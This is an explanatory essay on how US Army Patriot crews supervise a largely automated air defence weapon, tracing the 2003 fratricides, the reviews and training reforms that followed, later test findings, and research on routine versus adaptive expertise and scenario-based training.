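# Crew expertise and calibrated trust in automated weapons, from Patriot to AI-enabled units

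## How a Patriot crew supervises an automated weapon

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that uses its own missiles to shoot down aircraft and missiles. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Its computers can run an engagement from the first radar return to the launch, and a small crew oversees them. When Iran attacked Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025, two Patriot batteries with about 44 American soldiers in total stayed behind to defend it, according to 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack ‘largest single Patriot engagement in US military history’*.

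A Patriot crew spends most of its day watching a weapon that operates mostly on its own. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The military calls this fratricide, which means killing or shooting down one's own or allied forces. Official reviews partly blamed the Army's crew training, and the losses prompted Army research on what a person must know to supervise such a weapon. The goal is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand.

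### From radar return to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a truck-mounted cabin, called the engagement control station, where the crew sits. When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of where the object is and where it is heading. Software then classifies the track. The classes that matter here are aircraft, tactical ballistic missiles (short-range rockets that fall on their target along an arc) and anti-radiation missiles (which home on a radar's emissions and so threaten the battery itself).

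The software classifies a track mainly by its flight profile, which it compares with stored criteria. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry into one of the 2003 losses, reports that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide.

In a separate step, the battery identifies aircraft by sending a coded radio challenge, known as Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which a working transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A valid reply protects the aircraft. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of identity, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either, but the Patriot software counted it as one sign of a hostile missile.

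The computer next works out which tracks are hostile and threatening, and in what order to engage them, as the Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes. It shows the result to the crew and then, depending on the mode, either fires or waits for a command. A person can still abort the missile in flight.

Two people in the control station carry out an engagement. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, the tactical control officer decides what a track is and whether to engage it, while the tactical control assistant helps with the track data and fires. The U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019) describes the same arrangement, with an enlisted soldier launching on the officer's authorisation. If a track's identity is in doubt, the crew can challenge it again, call up its flight history or ask other sources, such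 as radar aircraft, provided the communication links work.

One level up, the battalion has its own cabin, the Information and Coordination Central. A tactical director and an assistant man its two consoles, according to another Army manual, *FM 44-100-2*. They coordinate several batteries at once, so a label they put on a track influences the crews in every control station below them. They can also order batteries to engage or to change the state of their launchers. Above the battalion, an Air Force authority controls permission to fire. In 2003 the main exception was self-defence, which allowed a battery to shoot at an anti-radiation missile coming at it without permission.

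### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The crew sees the same track in both modes and can, in principle, reach the same decision. But if the crew is too slow, distracted or unsure to act, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and launches in automatic mode.

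*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves; at step six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto. Patriot's two modes correspond roughly to these adjacent steps, but in *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley sees a much bigger gap between them. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems, describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

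Part of the reason is where that logic came from. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted it from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the 1970s designed to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, in crowded air where misclassification and misidentification are far more likely. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the algorithms too brittle for ordinary air threats, meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it issued guidance instructing units not to use automatic mode.

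Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, and crews first used it in combat against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Bertuccelli estimates that detection takes about 20 seconds, the officer needs 10 to 60 to verify the track, and selecting a launcher and loading the missile with data takes another 20. That comes to between 50 and 100 seconds, while an Iraqi Al Samoud missile has a flight time of three to four minutes. On those estimates, a crew might have a little time to spare against a single missile, but not against several at once. Hawley is no enthusiast for automatic mode, but he accepts that defence against a mass missile attack clearly requires something like it. He also considers the details of any ballistic missile engagement too complex and too fast for a person to work through directly.

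The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that Patriot batteries detected 20 missiles that did not exist during the 1991 Gulf War, all in the first week of the air war. Accounts differ on whether the batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at these false targets. Stray signals from jamming pods, airport radars and other friendly equipment had entered through the open back of the Patriot radar. Computers directed the response, and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. Units then switched to a mode in which operators decided whether to fire.

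That correction is hard to reconcile with Hawley's recollection that the Army came home from the war very confident in automatic mode and stayed with it. Perhaps the batteries and the Army as a whole drew different lessons. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and found that the operating protocol was again largely automatic by 2003.

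### The shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They challenged the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer, most likely because the aircraft's transponder had lost power without a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, within the rules of engagement, and killed both airmen.

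After that loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready, which was meant to allow a second look. On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared. According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director wanted to prepare for a possible shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

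Accounts of the second case differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), reporting a summary by US Central Command, says that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile. In this account, they grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, the track was a phantom caused by radar interference, and nobody meant to order a shot. His version explains more, but he wrote it more than a decade later. The Defense Science Board conceded that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

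The operating mode in the Tornado case is also uncertain. Bertuccelli notes a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode, but the Ministry of Defence describes a crew that considered whether to fire and then launched. If the Ministry is right, the human decision to fire was no safeguard, because nearly all the crew's information came from the system whose output they were supposed to judge.

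In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) count 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were fratricides. The Defense Science Board adds a third incident, in which a US fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. The 18% excludes this incident because Patriot was the target. Bertuccelli identifies the fighter as an F-16 that destroyed the battery's radar after the radar had illuminated the aircraft. Nobody was hurt.

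The 18% is the share of Patriot's shots that were fratricides, and with only 11 shots, one fratricide fewer or more would have made it 10% or 25%. The chance that Patriot would fire on a given friendly aircraft was much lower. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, so two losses come to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. The two figures are consistent because friendly sorties outnumbered hostile ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare error per aircraft could account for a large share of the shots fired. A crew that had watched thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely would have had good reason to think the system's classification was excellent, but would still have needed to doubt it when it identified a target.

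### What the job demands of a person

In automatic mode, the crew exercises supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches a computer carry out the work and steps in when needed. Sheridan's interest in supervisory control grew out of space flight, where signals took too long to arrive for people on the ground to steer a craft directly, so some of the control had to be on board. A Patriot crew has only a few means of control. It can choose the mode, set launchers to ready or standby, question a track and stop a shot. Semi-automatic mode keeps the officer more directly involved, but the officer still acts on a track that the computer has already classified.

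Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention while nothing happens. Hawley and colleagues cite laboratory work in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In Iraq, about 60 American and allied Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles in a month, so a typical crew probably went the whole war without a real target.

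When that minute comes, the supervisor needs situation awareness. The standard definition, which Hawley and Mares take from the psychologist Mica Endsley and her co-authors, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do next. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had the first level, since they saw the symbol and noted the missing IFF reply. They had trouble with the second because they had little information to suggest that the track was a friendly aircraft on its way home. That made the third level harder too, because the track's path was about to change. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director needed to be aware of his own weapon as well as the sky, and he lost track of its mode.

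Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, and it makes people less attentive to contrary evidence. By Central Command's account, the Patriot crews in the F/A-18 case showed something close to it when they treated agreement between stations as confirmation. Two batteries that classify tracks by the same kind of logic can make the same mistake, so the second report was weaker evidence than it seemed. The term fits the Patriot crew in the Tornado case less well, because they did check, using IFF, and the check failed. An Army board later held that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the F/A-18 shot after launch, a finding that Hawley attributes to hindsight. Calling something automation bias requires showing that a better check was possible in the time available, and in both cases that is still disputed or unknown.

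Hawley and Mares call the underlying contradiction the Catch-22 of human supervisory control. The Army installs the computer because it does the job better than a person, then keeps a person at the console to catch its mistakes. But to catch a mistake, the supervisor has to know the right answer, and so has to do the computer's task better than the computer does, within seconds. Drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, Hawley and colleagues add that if engineers could specify the correct behaviour completely, a computer would carry it out faster and more reliably than anyone, and there would be no reason to keep a person in the control loop.

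A supervisor who is no better than the computer at reading radar returns can still help if they have information it lacks, such as which aircraft are due back and by what route. In Hawley's diagram of the Patriot decision cycle, people apply this kind of outside information and context to what the radar reports. The Tornado battery was cut off from most of that information, and the British inquiry thought it likely that a wider picture would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. A supervisor who has only the computer's information can do little except delay firing. Delay would probably have saved the Tornado that night, since the inquiry judged that the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the same delay could have got the crew killed if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

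In 2007, Hawley and Mares thought better design and deeper expertise could manage the problem but never remove it. Ten years later, Hawley was more pessimistic. He thought it was in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he was no longer sure what it would mean for a crew to be "adequately trained" to do so.

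## What the 2003 reviews said about crew training and what the Army changed

When Hawley voiced his doubts in 2017, the Army had been trying to improve Patriot training for more than a decade, an effort that began with the reviews of the two shootdowns. All the reviewers criticized the Army's crew training, but they disagreed about how much it mattered compared with faulty equipment, poor communications and the way commanders used the weapon.

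### What the reviewers found

The Army's boards of inquiry examined the shootdowns themselves. Their reports remain secret, and their best-known findings are those quoted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking soldiers' abilities into account when it develops equipment.) According to Hawley, the Army board criticised air defence training for relying on "rote drills" instead of exercising crews' judgement. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" to hand to crews "trained to such a limited standard."

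The Patriot community taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to move and set up the battery, as a routine to master, and units then assessed crews on those routines. A crew that passed and its commander had some reason to believe the crew was ready for combat, because the assessment could not reveal that the crew couldn't tell when the computer was wrong.

An Army board also recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to abort the missile. That recommendation is in tension with the criticism of training. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged. The evidence may have been clear enough for even a badly trained officer to act on, but outsiders can't check that while the reports stay secret.

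Hawley is not a neutral source on those reports. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he described the dangers of automating air defence, and a warrant officer from the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. That is a good reason to take him seriously, but he also chose which of the board's words to publish.

The British inquiry dealt only with the Tornado. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Aviation Safety Network lists eight contributory factors from the inquiry, one of which combines Patriot's firing doctrine and crew training. The others include the classification criteria for anti-radiation missiles, the battery's autonomous operation, the aircraft's own IFF equipment and the control of the airspace.

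It makes sense to pair doctrine with training. Hawley describes a culture in which crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. More training in that doctrine would have made a crew faster to fire, which would have increased the danger to friendly aircraft such as the Tornado.

Major General Vane, who had complained of his operators' "absolute trust in automation," wanted the Army Research Laboratory to find out how air defence had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. He didn't want another analysis of the shootdowns themselves. The laboratory called the project Patriot Vigilance. Over the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley's team read the boards' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

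The team traced the problem to the system's design. Engineers had automated some functions and left the rest to the crew, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades didn't fully fix this, and the information never reached the crews' training or procedures. This is the most damaging finding in the reviews for calibrated trust, because the Army had evidence about when Patriot was likely to be wrong, yet let crews go on believing that it would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

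The Army had also tended to put inexperienced people in key seats in the control station and the battalion cabin. The team thought all this had made crews prone to automation bias by 2003. It warned against blaming the crews too much, and pointed to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

One of the team's two recommendations in October 2004 was to redesign the operators' role so that soldiers rather than the computer make the final decision to fire. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) later set the standard that a firing decision must come from conscious problem solving. A crew that merely goes along with the system's recommendation doesn't meet it, even if a person presses the button.

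The team also told the Army to reconsider how much expertise the job requires. Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that they chose the word "expertise" over "training" because they thought traditional Army training didn't produce expertise.

A Defense Science Board task force met from August 2003 to June 2004 to assess Patriot's performance in Iraq and to decide whether a planned successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), could incorporate the lessons. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

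In discussing the shootdowns, the task force first criticised the identification equipment. The encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. They then criticised the weak links between air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone." Their third criticism was that Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach that suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. They asked for more operator control, with software, displays and training changed to support it, and for safe return corridors for aircraft.

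The board's public summary, dated January 2005, contains little else about training. The full report is secret, but Hawley and colleagues published an extract in which the board asked for training on confusing and complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises." These are events the crew hasn't been told to expect, so it can't prepare the right response.

The order of blame matters because it determines what to fix. A working IFF reply would probably have saved the Tornado, however badly the Army had trained the crew. It would have done much less for the F/A-18 if Hawley is right that the batteries were responding to a phantom missile, because then nobody was trying to identify an aircraft. In that case, the surer remedy was for the tactical director to understand the system well enough to know what the weapon would do when a launcher came to ready.

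The reviewers' agreement is also a little weaker than it looks, because they drew on much of the same evidence. Hawley's team read the Army boards' documents, and the Defense Science Board task force heard briefings from Army officials and from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. Still, the task force finished its work before Hawley's team reported, and it had no obvious stake in his theory of automation.

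### Changes to who decides

The first change came during the war. After the second shootdown, Hawley writes, the Air Force withdrew all authority to fire from Patriot units, even in self-defence. A battery could shoot only when the Air Force specifically authorised it. This moved the decision to people with a wider view of the air battle. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the restriction took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

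The Army also changed the controls. Some crews had kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic shots, the practice that went wrong in the F/A-18 case. According to Armed Forces Journal, a new setting called Weapon Safe prevented automatic shots without the drawbacks of standby, because operators had to consent explicitly to each engagement. Under Weapon Safe, bringing launchers to ready should no longer cause them to fire automatically. Of all the reforms, this one probably addressed the cause of the F/A-18 loss most directly.

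But it didn't give the operator better grounds for consenting. Hawley's team were mildly surprised that operators still needed better training, and found that design and training were more closely linked than they had first assumed. Each change in the controls altered how crews used the system, so crews had something new to learn.

A more ambitious idea was the Fire Coordination Center, a larger team in the battalion command post that might take over firing decisions from the two people in the control station. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, where a team combines information from many sources. The Army still had to show that a larger team would make better decisions and could make them in time. In the Tornado case, the British account gives the crew about a minute, which is long enough to consult a larger team, but Hawley puts the time at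 under ten seconds, which probably isn't.

The Navy's record suggests that a bigger team isn't enough. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Hawley lists that accident among the warnings missing from the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot. More recently, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

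### The 2006 test and the attempt to reform training

The Army designed Patriot's sixth software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of the faults that had surfaced in Iraq. It prepared a unit to test the upgrade together with the Fire Coordination Center. Hawley's team watched the preparations from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and warned of problems.

Hawley reports that the unit was completing its training events without reaching its performance objectives. The trainers had set inadequate standards, used unsuitable methods and given crews too little useful feedback. They had also lost sight of the test's main purpose, fighting an air battle. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections, were still far too common. The test took place three years after the shootdowns, and the unit had software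 meant to prevent a repeat and researchers on hand to point out problems.

Poor preparation also made the test a weak trial of the reforms, though the results did show that crews were still struggling. If a badly trained crew shoots down a friendly aircraft while using new software, it is hard to tell whether the software or the crew was at fault, or whether a well-trained crew would have benefited from the new command post.

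The Army's own evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than the current training standard provided, but according to Hawley, the request for permission to field it mostly ignored the human-performance problems. He says officials had for years dismissed such problems as training issues to fix later, then mostly never fixed them.

The laboratory and the Air Defense School then demonstrated what better training might look like. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit worked through prototype lessons on separate training equipment, with expert crew members as instructors. The lessons used deliberate practice, in which people repeatedly work on the parts of a job they find hard and get feedback on each attempt. Armed Forces Journal reports positive results on all counts, including performance and how well people received the training, but this assessment comes from the team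 that built the course and includes no scores.

Afterwards the Army let units get the training equipment, but it did little about the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Hawley saw this as typical of a wider preference for buying hardware over changing how people teach.

Patriot has had a built-in simulator, the troop proficiency trainer, since the Army first fielded the system. Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues (2012), in the Institute for Defense Analyses study *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)*, report that the trainer had few scenarios, could not freeze or replay them, and gave no feedback. Researchers had noticed in 1988 that after enough repetitions, trainees memorized where and when each target would appear.

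That is a problem for any reform that relies on adding scenarios. A crew that practises the Tornado shootdown several times will learn to recognise it, but may be no better prepared for an accident that nobody has scripted. A scenario based on the events of 2003 also stops being a surprise once the crew has seen it or heard about it from another crew.

Brooks and colleagues concluded that the Army had upgraded Patriot for more than 20 years without updating operator training to match. Even the official analysis of the crew's tasks, which trainers use to decide what to teach, had not kept up with the hardware and software. The study relies heavily on Hawley for events after 2003, so it is only partly an independent source, but its account of the training equipment draws on separate research going back to the early 1980s.

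### What later tests found

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees weapons tests and reports on them each year, had no part in designing the training reforms. DOT&E reported that PDB-6, the Patriot version tested in 2006, had increased some operators' workload and, for some operations, required expertise beyond the Army's training standard. In its report for 2010, DOT&E assessed the next version, PDB-6.5, and found that Patriot's complexity had exceeded operators' capabilities and training.

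The PDB-7 test ran from May 2012 to January 2013. In its report for 2013, DOT&E wrote that training "remains inadequate" to prepare operators for complex engagements, and that the same had been true in the two previous tests. Before the test, the Army had transferred many of the unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. The result is therefore a less reliable measure of the whole force, though it shows how quickly a unit could lose its skill.

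By then the Army had satisfactorily addressed 14 of DOT&E's 21 outstanding recommendations. "Improve Patriot training" was among the seven still open. Some of the others relate directly to the events of 2003. DOT&E wanted Patriot to train and test in large exercises with many types of aircraft. It also wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the threat the computer had misclassified the Tornado as. For flight tests, it asked for target launches without warning, within longer time windows, much as the Defense Science Board had asked for surprises in training nine years earlier.

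The Defense Science Board had expected MEADS to replace Patriot fully by about 2015, and hoped that its all-round radars and better connections would give crews a fuller picture. But the Pentagon decided not to field MEADS, and in 2013 it ended its part in developing the system. Crews would have to use an upgraded Patriot for longer than the board had planned.

DOT&E reached the same conclusion about training in 2014, and repeated the PDB-7 finding in 2015 and 2016 as a risk for the next version. These later reports add little new evidence because they rely on an earlier test. The next independent check was the PDB-8 operational test. DOT&E reported in 2017 that Patriot had successfully engaged all five targets and that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in the three previous tests.

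Those two results are compatible, because a live intercept shows that the missile, radar and crew can hit a known target, while a complex engagement may require the crew to work out whether there is a target at all. However, the public reports don't describe how the crews failed, and DOT&E kept much of the detail in classified reports. "Inadequate" might mean that crews shot at friendly aircraft, missed hostile ones or handled several missiles badly, and each failure would need different training.

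For 2018, DOT&E again listed training among Patriot's "long-standing shortfalls" and reported new problems in how the system and its operators worked together. The same test supplied data for the decisions to field PDB-8 and to put the new missile into full production. As with PDB-6, poor training results apparently did not delay the equipment, which may help explain why the problem lasted so long. A radar or missile that falls short can delay a programme, but officials can respond to poor training by promising to train people later.

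Hawley's judgement in 2017 fits the test office's findings. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot isn't always right. The Army had added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors also taught crews to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. Querying is central to calibrated trust because it lets a supervisor who doubts a classification check it, instead of ignoring the doubt or refusing to fire.

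Most of these changes, however, were additions to an older curriculum. The Army had not substantially lengthened its courses, and it still moved operators on before they became proficient. It had not adopted the new training approaches researchers recommended. In tests of new software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not go as expected. Hawley was judging what the Army had done with his own recommendations, so he was likely to be somewhat disappointed. But four operational tests over about a decade had supported the same conclusion, and DOT&E had no such stake in the outcome.

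The Army also struggled to deliver the training it already had. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that maintenance delays were keeping equipment from soldiers who needed it for training. Shephard Media's *Patriot maintenance delays hindering US Army training* reported that over half the Patriot force was deployed, stationed abroad or preparing to deploy at the time. A longer course would have added to the demand for the same equipment and people.

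### Combat in 2025 and 2026

Patriot crews have since had far more combat experience, including the defence of Al Udeid in June 2025 and the war with Iran that began in 2026. Success against ballistic missiles is good evidence that crews can do the job automatic mode exists for, but weaker evidence that they can spot a misclassified friendly aircraft. Likewise, the nine successful engagements in 2003 did not indicate that crews would fire on friendly aircraft in the other two.

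Four weeks into the 2026 war, retired colonel David Shank said in The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* that American crews were performing "extremely well." He credited decades of rehearsal and detailed reviews after each failure. Shank used to run the Army's Air Defense Artillery School and admitted to being a little biased. He spoke as a private consultant, and mostly about stopping missiles and drones, so his comments don't show whether crews have become better at questioning the system.

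The friendly-fire losses of the 2026 war don't settle the question either. On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command first attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). That wording could easily suggest a ground battery, as in 2003. But people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Central Command declined to comment while the investigation continued.

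In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service had listed all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. The listing confirms friendly fire but does not establish that a ground-based crew was involved. If a fighter pilot fired, the losses concern a different kind of training.

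## Procedural drill and adaptive expertise

The reviewers of the 2003 shootdowns asked the Army for crews with judgement and expertise, but an instructor can't tell from either word what to teach. Research on how children learn offers a more useful distinction. In *Two Courses of Expertise*, Hatano and Inagaki (1984) asked why some people who repeat a skill hundreds of times come to understand it, while others only get faster.

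### Routine and adaptive expertise

Routine expertise is reliable performance in situations like those a person trained for. Adaptive expertise is the ability to notice when a situation does not fit the drill and work out what to do. Hatano and Inagaki describe routine experts as fast and accurate but say they "lack flexibility and adaptability to new problems." Adaptive experts, in their account, carry out the same procedures efficiently and also know why they work. They can explain the principle, or at least tell which variations of a procedure would work, and they can change the procedure when conditions change.

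One of their examples is an amateur gardener who grows Saint Paulia flowers in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control. The gardener follows the instructions and gets good flowers without learning what the plant needs or what is in the fertiliser. A farmer growing rice outdoors has to cope with unusual weather and plant disease, and so learns how the plant responds. In a normal season, it would be hard to tell which grower understands plants.

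Routine expertise can still be impressive within its limits. Hatano and a colleague had found that masters of mental abacus arithmetic could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters or fruit names was ordinary.

Hatano and Inagaki suggested that three things influence which kind of expertise people develop. Natural variation in the work helps them develop adaptive expertise, because it forces them to adjust the procedure and see what happens. High stakes and rewards hinder it, because people then stick to the safe, conventional version of the procedure. In one of their experiments, students translating a letter looked up more words when they expected an assessment, but did less with the passages that required inference. The third influence is whether the people around a learner value understanding or quick performance.

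They offered this as speculation and admitted they had little evidence. If they were right, Patriot crews before 2003 had little chance of becoming adaptive experts, because the built-in simulator repeated the same targets, units assessed crews on set routines, and the prevailing culture favored quick reactions.

### One false track, two crews

A battery might face a false ballistic missile track like the one that, in Hawley's account, led to the loss of the F/A-18. The battery is in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and its launchers are on standby. A missile symbol appears, and the battalion orders the battery to bring its launchers to ready.

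One crew knows only the steps. It has practised them many times, and the symbol always stood for a missile. The officer acknowledges the order, the assistant readies the launchers, and the system fires at a target that doesn't exist. An evaluator with a checklist might find no errors in how the crew carried out the procedure.

Another crew knows how the system can go wrong. The officer remembers that several friendly radars are operating nearby and that stray signals can produce false tracks. The officer switches the battery to semi-automatic mode before the crew readies the launchers as ordered. The crew then calls up the track's history and asks whether a different kind of sensor has detected a launch. If none has, and the track doesn't behave like a missile in flight, the officer holds fire and reports a suspected false track.

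That crew could still get it wrong. If the answer from the other sensor doesn't come in time, the officer has to choose, and if the missile is real, waiting may cost lives. But the crew has a reason for its doubt and a way to test it, which depend on knowing several specific things:

- How the software classifies tracks, and so which friendly aircraft could get a missile's label.
- What can create a phantom track or silence a friendly aircraft's IFF reply.
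- Which outside information can refute the display, such as the routes of returning aircraft, a radar of a different type or the absence of any launch report.
- What each switch does in each mode, especially that readying a launcher removes the last barrier to an automatic shot.

The battalion's tactical director needs this knowledge as much as the crew does, since in this case the dangerous order comes from the director. Hawley and colleagues add that crews should know how reliable the system is, what causes its errors and how field conditions affect them. To provide that information, developers have to test the system until it fails and report the results honestly. The laboratory team still wasn't sure that even well-prepared operators could always tell when to discount a recommendation.

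### How crews build a mental model

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman divides learning a complex skill into three phases, which Hawley and colleagues apply to air defence. In accretion, trainees accumulate facts, such as what each symbol means and where each switch is. In tuning, they turn those facts into skill through long practice under a coach. In restructuring, they reorganise what they know into a better mental model, meaning the understanding of how a system works that they use to predict what it will do.

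Accretion and tuning fit into ordinary training. Restructuring takes reflection and comparison with related fields, so Hawley and colleagues assign it to private study and professional military education. A crew that knows only the steps may have spent plenty of time on tuning, but it lacks a mental model that connects the launcher switch to the firing mode.

Trainees form a mental model whether or not anyone teaches them one. Someone who has only seen correct classifications will reasonably conclude that the classifications are correct, and more of the same practice will strengthen that belief. The laboratory therefore recommended deliberate practice, with a coach who explains each mistake, rather than the "free play" it often saw in units, in which crews ran through a scenario without close supervision and got little useful feedback.

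An automated console is also a poor place to learn. In a manual system, a novice can begin with easy cases and work up to harder ones. An automated system often does the whole job or none of it, which leaves the novice little to practise. The psychologist Gary Klein pointed out that software that filters information for operators can also hide the cues novices need to learn from. Hawley and colleagues left open whether trainees should start on less automated equipment.

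Klein also studied how experts make decisions under time pressure. In his recognition-primed decision model, as Hawley and Mares present it, experts notice cues that form a familiar pattern and recall an action that worked before, instead of scoring a list of options and picking the best, as the textbook method does. Before they commit to the action, they imagine carrying it out, using their mental model to predict the result. Both crews in the example recognise a missile track and think of readying the launchers, but only the crew with a good mental model foresees an automatic shot.

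Recognition fits awkwardly with the laboratory's own standard, which requires conscious problem solving behind every firing decision, because an expert who recognises a pattern may not be solving anything consciously. Hawley and Mares more or less reconcile the two by treating the transition as a skill in which crews must learn to notice when to stop working automatically and start thinking. That is a reasonable aim, but it assumes that something about the situation will strike the crew as odd, and very little would have done so in the Tornado case.

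### Scenarios and their shelf life

Crews rarely see a false track outside training, so they must practise on scripted ones. The laboratory adopted a training cycle that the psychologist Janis Cannon-Bowers and her colleagues published in 1998. It begins with a task analysis, in which trainers break the job into skills, including mental ones such as questioning a classification. They then turn these skills into learning objectives. For the false track, an objective might be that the crew establishes its firing mode before it readies a launcher.

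The trainers then script events that require the skill, in this case a phantom track and an order to ready the launchers while the battery is in automatic mode. They choose a measure and a standard, such as whether the crew checked the mode and how quickly. After the run they diagnose any failure, because a crew that never looked at the mode needs different help from one that looked and thought "ready" was harmless. Finally, an instructor explains why each decision was right or wrong, and the crew tries again while the mistake is fresh.

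Hawley and colleagues warn that trainees can pass every individual task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle, so advanced training needs standards for the whole job. Test scripts should also mix false tracks with real missiles that look much the same at first, because a crew that refuses every shot would get a perfect score on a test made up only of false tracks.

Hawley and colleagues thought even a good scenario lost its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and begin to "game" it. They cite no experiment for that number, so it is probably best treated as a rule of thumb. At that rate, a crew that ran one advanced scenario a week would need about 17 new ones written each year.

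Scenarios based on the events of 2003 also become less useful with repetition. The engineer Jens Rasmussen had described this problem in general: trainees come to treat an abnormal event as a known fault with a known remedy, instead of an example of the many things that could go wrong. A crew might learn to switch to semi-automatic mode for a phantom track near other Patriot radars, and then fail to suspect a phantom with a different cause. Rasmussen also noted that trainers cannot simulate a fault nobody has discovered.

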